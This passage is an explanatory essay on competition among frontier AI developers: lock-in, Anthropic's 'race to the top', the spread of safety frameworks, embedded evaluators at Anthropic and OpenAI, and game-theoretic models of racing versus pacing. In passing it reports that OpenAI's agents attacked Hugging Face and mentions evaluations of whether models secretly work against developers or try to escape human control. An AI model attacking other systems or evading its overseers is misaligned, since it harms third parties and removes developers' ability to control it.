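An early decision about a technology's direction matters more if later users cannot easily reverse it. Economists call this lock-in, when people keep using a technology because so many others already do.

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how this can happen in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose that once either is ten users ahead, even buyers who would naturally prefer the other one choose it. From then on it wins every buyer. If A starts with a head start of fewer than ten users,

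chance that A wins = (10 + A's head start) / 20

With no head start, each technology has a 50% chance of winning. A developer can raise A's chance to 70% by giving it to four users before the contest begins, but doing so has no effect once B is 20 users ahead. The winner in Arthur's model may also be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run. He suggests that light-water nuclear reactors may be an example, because American power companies adopted a design first developed for submarines.

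The historian Paul David (1985) made a similar argument about keyboards in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The QWERTY layout suited early typewriters, whose moving parts could jam. Typists learned it because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

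Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed on the new layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also argue more broadly that a much better technology gives somebody a chance to make money. Its owner can lend machines, pay for training or offer low prices until enough people switch. They conclude that bad choices worth correcting should seldom last.

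Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, since the evidence that QWERTY is much worse than other layouts is weak. But their mechanism depends on users being willing to pay for the improvement, so it works less well when the harm falls on other people, as it did with CFCs. A harmful direction in AI could persist for the same reason, even if every customer could switch easily.

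Competition can also undo a cautious choice. If customers dislike Fable 5's safeguards and a rival offers a similar model without them, some will switch. The effects of Project Glasswing on software should last longer, because a company that repaired a flaw in May 2026 does not have to repair it again when attackers get better models, and it has no commercial reason to undo the repair.

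## When do rivals copy a cautious developer?

A developer that holds back gives the world little extra time unless its rivals become more careful too. Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on rivals following its example, which he calls a "race to the top".

### How the race to the top should work

In Amodei's account of a "race to the top", a company first shows that a careful practice is feasible. Competition for staff, customers and reputation then pushes its rivals to match it. The phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei compares the process with Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

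Job candidates are his main example. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If a company loses ten candidates a year because it lacks the practice, and values each at $5 million, it should be willing to spend up to $50 million a year on the practice. That would cover a team of outside evaluators, but not months of lost sales at a company that earns billions.

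Amodei names no practice or company in this account, so outsiders cannot check it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may say they care about a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, and that other companies may then overestimate how much it matters for hiring.

Amodei says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Customers have good reason to pay for safeguards that protect them, but less reason to pay for those that protect strangers, such as Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. Press coverage probably matters most after an accident. OpenAI, for instance, promised to admit outside evaluators after its agents' attack on Hugging Face alarmed the public.

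Published methods spread more easily because the inventor has already paid for the research. Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons, according to Anthropic (2026). A rival may want such a tool anyway because it doesn't want its product to help a terrorist.

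Legislators can also require all developers to adopt one company's practice. The existing practice gives them a text to start from and evidence that a company can comply. The law then applies even to developers that would never have copied the practice by choice.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Written safety frameworks are the best-documented test of the argument. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the approach to be "exportable" and hoped from the start that others would copy it.

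OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish their own frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted such a framework, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

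The later documents kept the idea that a company should identify catastrophic risks in advance, test for them and explain its safeguards. They differ more on what a company must do if its safeguards are not ready.

| Document | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | No release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high" |
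| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No general duty to halt, but the company must follow its own framework |

Companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is too much. The EU code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to halt when risk is unacceptable, but each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. California's law doesn't require a halt, but it makes a company's own promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

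Rivals can copy a cautious developer's exceptions as well as its rules. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025.

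### Anthropic drops its promise to halt

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause. Its main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and other companies to act. Anthropic had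 also planned some safeguards for later models that probably no single company could put in place alone. RAND had concluded that the highest level of security against theft by states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old promise. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

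The company kept its existing safeguards, but most of its promises to delay now depend on its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. For such models it promises to delay in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead.
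- If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless. Such a race is likely, since the American companies are usually only a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, and its six-week delay is evidence that it sometimes chooses to wait, but rivals and the public can't rely on this as much as they could on a promise.

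Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider all such commitments worthless and ask why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund were less troubled, because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, in which the company explains every three to six months why it is going ahead despite the risks. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing similar reports.

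### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also admit them. The companies have since carried out their promises in different ways.

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the work but concedes that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, asking that embedded evaluators have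 no other significant business with AI companies. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition.

METR, which takes no money from AI companies, is a better test. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Critics still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

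OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its terms, published in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways.

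| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to escape human control |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legal advice and model design | Selected models, training data and records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free only with pre-approved staff |
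| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove narrow kinds of information | OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages and casual conversations can alert evaluators to problems they did not know to look for. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in October, accuses the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet and that it expects to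 deepen the relationships.

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to what both companies promised, but only with METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so its rights are weaker than Apollo's at OpenAI.

Good access also does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says that the project began before the September promise and is separate from it. He argues that the removed details could have helped other companies go faster. A company that wants to slow the field faces a conflict here,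 because the evidence that would let outsiders check its pace may also help its rivals.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a company can arrange an independent evaluation without letting the evaluators work inside the company.

### Do cautious newcomers speed up the race?

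A company must build frontier AI to set an example at the frontier, and doing so adds a competitor. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to adopt better safety practices, but also to pursue superintelligence themselves. He considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still improve its rivals' practices, though less strongly.

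OpenAI's history supports the objection. Its founders wanted an alternative to Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. They made OpenAI a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. But OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to release its own chatbot, Bard, in a hurry, within four months.

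Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI is less clear. It held back Claude until after ChatGPT was public, so it did not start the race that followed. But once it began selling strong models, OpenAI and Google had another rival to keep up with. Some of its staff would otherwise have worked for those companies and sped them up, which offsets some of the acceleration that Anthropic's founding may have caused. They might also have made those companies more careful.

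Amodei replies that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. If several organisations will build powerful AI anyway, the risk depends on how they build it, and a careful company can influence that.

A tenth competitor adds less pressure than a second or third, so this reply works best for a company that joins a crowded field, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

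Much of the remaining disagreement is about how good safety practices can become. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Spreading safeguards could be worth some acceleration in AI development if better versions would also control superintelligence. Otherwise, the world gets dangerous AI sooner with little benefit.

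### Cheap and costly practices

Rivals copied the safety frameworks when promising to pause was easy. In 2023, nobody expected to have to keep that promise soon. Anthropic withdrew its promise once keeping it looked likely to require a large sacrifice. The number of companies with a framework is therefore weak evidence about how many would pause.

Rivals can also copy the visible part of a practice and leave out the most burdensome part. Job candidates can easily find out whether a company has outside evaluators, but not what those evaluators are allowed to read. OpenAI adopted the idea of embedded evaluators and agreed to public reports, but it restricted evaluators' access to its staff and messages, from which an outsider might learn its secrets. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources,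 or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Anthropic's own policy treats practices differently depending on how burdensome they are. If a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

Companies sometimes adopt costly practices, but often for reasons other than a rival's example. OpenAI, for instance, introduced costly monitoring after dangerous incidents with its own agents.

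### What would show that one company influenced another?

Anthropic published its safety framework before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs, but that does not prove that they followed its example. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar frameworks even if Anthropic had not.

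The evidence that OpenAI copied Anthropic is better for embedded evaluators, since Altman made his promise on the same day as Amodei, but it is weaker for what OpenAI did next. In its November announcement, OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord and to its earlier work with outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As part of that earlier work, METR reports, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. California also sued OpenAI over its safety record at about the time of the announcement. Anthropic probably influenced the timing and wording of Altman's promise, but OpenAI might have let more evaluators in anyway.

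Internal records would be more convincing, for instance records showing that managers discussed candidates they lost to Anthropic and then changed a policy. Researchers could also compare companies that compete with Anthropic for staff with those that rarely do, such as Chinese developers. If Amodei is right about job candidates, the companies that compete for staff should adopt Anthropic's practices sooner, even where the law and public pressure are the same.

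Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 from its promise to halt also tests whether rivals copy it. If other companies drop their own promises and give the same reasons, they were probably following Anthropic or using it as an excuse. Companies that keep their promises have reasons of their own. The six-week delay tests whether rivals will copy a practice that sets a developer back. If a rival postponed its own training with no law or recent accident to explain the decision, that would be better evidence for the race to the top than another published framework.

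## When does it pay competing developers to slow down?

Slowing down costs a company far more than most safety practices do, so a profit-seeking company needs a stronger reason to do it than a rival's example. Researchers look for such reasons using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. For example, each company may do best by hurrying because the others are hurrying, even if all of them would prefer a slower race.

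### A race with a finishing line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability score between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

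The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε:

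1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it expects to gain εse/μ.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous, so it expects to lose ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their hostility rises. It increases with μ, because cutting corners wins fewer races when teams differ a lot in skill.

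Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

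Knowledge raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When capabilities are public, the strongest team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so two closely matched teams take large risks even if both are very capable.

There are exceptions. More teams can be safer if each knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than haste, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful and still expect to win. With μ (the importance of skill relative to haste) at 5 and e (hostility between teams) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Public information can also be safer than private information when skill matters little and hostility is low. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5,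 the chance of disaster is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

The model describes a single race, in which each team chooses its safety level once and the race ends when the first AI appears. It fits today's AI industry less well, because AI companies release one system after another and can respond to their rivals. A company can therefore offer to slow down if the others do too.

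### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, ask what would make such an offer attractive. They consider two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. The numbers in this example are invented and show what one company gets:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
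|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

The company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. If the rival faces the same payoffs, both cut corners and get 4, although both could have had 10. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- High trust. Each company thinks the other will probably be careful.
- Shared upside. Both gain a lot if both are careful, for instance because customers pay more for safe products. This raises the 10.
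- Low exposure. A careful company loses little if its rival cuts corners, which raises the 2.
- Low advantage. A company gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful, which lowers the 12. This is harder to achieve when companies are close together, because a small burst of speed can change who is ahead.
- Shared downside. Both do badly if both cut corners, which lowers the 4.

Trust alone cannot solve the problem in the table, because even a company that is certain its rival will be careful gets 12 from cutting corners and only 10 from being careful. If the 12 were an 8, the company would choose to be careful whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. A fine of 3 for cutting corners would remove the need for trust. It would reduce the 12 to 9 and the 4 to 1, so being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

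Companies that deal with each other for years have a further reason to cooperate, because a rival can retaliate later. Askell and colleagues therefore think their one-off game is, if anything, too pessimistic about cooperation. The game also leaves out that companies can be partly careful, can neglect safety unintentionally and may be unsure whether a rival has kept its word. It assumes that being first is an advantage, but in some industries latecomers do better because they learn from the leader.

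### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a race without a finishing line, in which two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. It has four parts:

- Speed. Each company increases its capability at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing).
- Safety. A threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.
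- Risk. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The hazard rate depends only on the more capable company, and it stays the same or rises as that company gets further above the threshold.
- Profit. A company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns exp(αA − βB) a year. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

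Pausing does not remove the danger at once. A company that is already above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

### When joint pacing is worth more than joint racing

Suppose both companies start at the threshold and each earns 1 a year. For simplicity, suppose the hazard rate is a constant, λ, everywhere above the threshold.

If both pace themselves, they advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. After t years each has gained gt in capability and earns exp(g(α − β)t), with no risk of disaster. A company values later profits less, at a discount rate r. Adding up all its future profits gives

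value of joint pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, each earns exp((α − β)t) after t years, but only if no disaster has happened by then, which has probability exp(−λt). The total is

value of joint racing = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the extra profit growth companies get from racing instead of pacing. They should give up this extra growth if the hazard rate is at least as large.

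Take α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25. A year of racing then raises a company's profit by about 65% if its rival stands still, and a year of racing by the rival cuts it by about 26%. Profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year if both race and 0.1 if both pace, a difference of (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing |
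|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 4 | 6.7 |

At a hazard rate of 0.05, both companies prefer to race even though they know that racing has a 39% chance of destroying them within ten years. They prefer it because profits grow quickly and they give little weight to money far in the future.

If the danger increases as companies move further above the threshold, no single λ describes it. Fudenberg and Koh then use the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value. For example, if rising danger reduced the value of racing to 5, the effective hazard would be 1/5 − (r − α + β) = 0.15 a year. The condition for pacing is the same, with the effective hazard in place of λ, but whether it holds now depends on how patient the companies are, because a patient company gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the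 race.

### Why companies may race anyway

The condition compares two futures, in each of which both companies make the same choice. Neither company can choose between those futures alone, so an equilibrium requires instead that neither would gain by changing only its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs that divide the possible levels of danger into three regions.

| Effective hazard | With the numbers above | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
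|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 a year | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 a year | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for joint pacing to be worth more than joint racing. Below it, a company that abandons a pacing agreement and races faces the same danger as if both had raced, and earns at least as much because a slower rival takes less of its profit.

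The upper cutoff is higher because a company that slows down alone gets less in return. When both companies slow down, each gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth from its own progress but recovers (1 − g)β because its rival also advances more slowly. A company that slows down alone recovers nothing, so it will do so only if it is ahead, where its own speed determines the danger, and if the reduction in danger is worth more than the full (1 − g)α. With these numbers, that requires an effective hazard above 0.25.

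At hazard rates between 0.1 and 0.25, the outcome depends on what companies expect of each other. At a rate of 0.2, pacing is worth 6.7 to each company and racing only 4, but two companies that expect each other to race will still race. Some AI executives describe a similar position. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

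In this middle region, a threat can sustain an agreement. Each company paces itself as long as the other does, and if either breaks the agreement, both race from then on. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that always races.

Even above the upper cutoff, a company that is level with a rival determined to race cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will move ahead and keep the frontier above the threshold.

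An agreement to slow down is easier to make before capability gets far ahead of safety. Suppose the companies are level, the hazard rate is 0.2 and both are already above the threshold. During a pause, their profits stop growing and the danger continues until safety catches up. With the numbers above, a pause of T years followed by pacing is worth (1 − x)/0.45 + 6.7x, where x = exp(−0.45T). This exceeds the 4 they would get from racing only if T is below about two years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both prefer to race, even though the danger per year is the same.

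Companies give up less by slowing down when safety research is faster. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and from 0.25 to 0.125. The model doesn't let companies raise g, although real companies can do so by paying for safety research and publishing the results. Some of the benefit then goes to their rivals.

Companies that cooperate may also choose something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under some conditions both can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold. These conditions hold in the example at any constant hazard rate from 0.1 up to 0.25, so an agreement that suits both companies may not be the safest one.

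### Hidden capability

So far we have assumed that each company can always see its rival's capability. In practice, AI companies often keep their best models private for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, rivals cannot see it and it produces neither profit nor danger.

A company can now break an agreement and race in secret for the length of the delay, which puts it (1 − g)L ahead before its rival can respond. With the numbers above, a year of secret racing puts the company half a unit of capability ahead. If both companies then race, the one that cheated keeps its lead and earns about 16% more than if both had raced from the start.

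How long a delay an agreement can survive depends on the danger. The paper's formula gives these limits for the example:

| Hazard rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | About 5 months |
| 0.12 | About 11 months |
| 0.15 | About 2.4 years |
| 0.2 | About 5.9 years |

Pacing fails below 0.1, however short the delay, but can last at 0.25 or above, however long the delay. Companies may still all race in every case, so openness about internal models can make an agreement workable without ensuring that companies reach one.

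These results complicate the case for staged release. A developer that keeps a finished model private for longer has more time to test it, but also leaves rivals unsure how far ahead it is. It can avoid this uncertainty by disclosing the model's capabilities before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could do this, although companies' attempts at verification have been limited.

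The incidents at OpenAI cast doubt on the assumption that a model is harmless before deployment. A hidden model can also speed up research on the next one. That would make secret racing more rewarding than in these calculations and shorten the delays an agreement could survive.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. The results differ because companies can do different things with the information in each model. In the earlier model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they use the information to decide how much safety to give up. In the later one, companies can see that a rival has broken an agreement and respond, which discourages cheating.

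Openness can have mixed effects even when companies can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study competing companies that cannot restart development once they stop. When one company stops, its rival learns of the decision after a random delay. Each company also suspects that its rival may never stop. If trust is very low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. If trust is moderate, companies may either race or stop together. If trust is high, two companies willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

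If companies learn sooner that a rival has stopped, an agreement to stop together can fail, because each is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop. If they learn sooner still, stopping first can become worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon find out and follow. In one of the paper's examples, each company thinks the other has about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If the example's rates are annual, stopping together is an equilibrium when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. It is not an equilibrium when news takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, and below seven months stopping first becomes worthwhile. The example uses an extreme hazard rate of 1 a year, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact times. It suggests that slightly better monitoring could sometimes do more harm than good.

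### Does anyone know the risk?

Unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real companies don't know exactly how dangerous racing is or where the safety threshold lies. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. The surveyed AI researchers put it at 5% to 10%, and the AI Futures Project puts it at 75%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate of 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety.

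Suppose each of these were the chance of disaster over an 18-month race, the length of the AI Futures Project's scenario. The matching hazard rates would be about 0.03 to 0.07 a year for the surveyed researchers, 0.19 for Samotsvety and 0.92 for the AI Futures Project. In the worked example, companies would race if they believed the surveyed researchers, could either race or pace themselves if they believed Samotsvety, and would have a strong reason to pace themselves if they believed the AI Futures Project. This is not a forecast, because the estimates answer different questions (Samotsvety's covers the whole period to 2100) and the profit figures are invented. But it shows that ordinary disagreement about the risk is large enough to change a company's best choice from racing to pacing itself.

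Disagreement between companies about the hazard rate makes this worse. If one company thinks the rate is 0.2 and its rival thinks it is 0.05, the rival expects to gain by racing and will break any pacing agreement. The more optimistic company sets the pace, whether or not it is right. Evidence that persuades the more optimistic company could do more to sustain an agreement than more evidence for one that is already worried.

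### What companies leave out of the calculation

In the model, a disaster costs the companies only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of harm to society.

In the worked example, at a hazard rate of 0.05, each company values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.7, so each gains 3.3 by racing. With the same discount rate, the present value of a harm of size K is K × 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or one-sixth of K. The harm to other people therefore outweighs the two companies' combined gain of 6.7 if K is more than 40, which is 20 times their combined annual profit at the start. For two companies that each earned $10 billion a year, that would be $400 billion, far less than Covid-19 cost the world.

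The calculation also leaves out people who would benefit from faster progress, such as patients waiting for a new treatment. Their gains could be larger than the companies' profits and would count in favour of racing. We can therefore use the model to predict what companies will find profitable, but not to determine which speed is best for everyone.

### When states join the race

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states have aims other than profit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Their choices depend on the gap in capability between them, the advantage of winning, how uncertain the technology is and how bad they think losing control of it would be. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.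 There are four possible results:

- Both states pause, because they think losing control would be so bad that winning is not worth the risk.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both pause or both race, depending on how far they trust each other, much as in the middle region for companies.
- The state that is ahead pauses, but the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

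Pausing becomes easier if winning brings a smaller advantage or if neither state is confident that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. These are better evidence of the public's views than of the views of the officials who would decide. Two of the researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

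Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that slows down waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety. States would find this wait especially hard to accept. A company may accept it if doing so protects enough future profit, but a government that values being ahead for military reasons has more to lose. Governments can also change companies' incentives, either by fining those that race or by pressing them to go faster.

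### More than two companies

The frontier has more than two developers, and more competitors usually make restraint harder. In Gan's model, each extra company gives every company a stronger reason to race, provided the total danger at a given speed stays the same. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) lets new developers enter the race over time, but only sketches a proof that cooperation can last.

Even one outsider could undermine an agreement between two companies to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whichever company is furthest ahead, so if a third company overtook the other two, they would be worse off for slowing down without making anyone safer.

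## How many developers must cooperate?

Whether one outsider can undo an agreement depends on how developers' actions combine. If a single release spreads a technology to everyone, the agreement works only if every developer able to release it holds back. If each developer's restraint helps a little, a few developers can make some difference even if the rest don't join. If developers imitate each other, a small group may be able to get the others to follow.

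### When one release is enough

A developer that publishes a model's weights or a crucial training method makes it available to everyone, whatever other developers decide. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model several actors who could each take a step like this. All of them want the best result for society, but each must estimate whether the step would do more good than harm, and every estimate contains random error. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one actor is optimistic enough to take it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

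Suppose each of n actors has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be beneficial, and they judge independently. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^n

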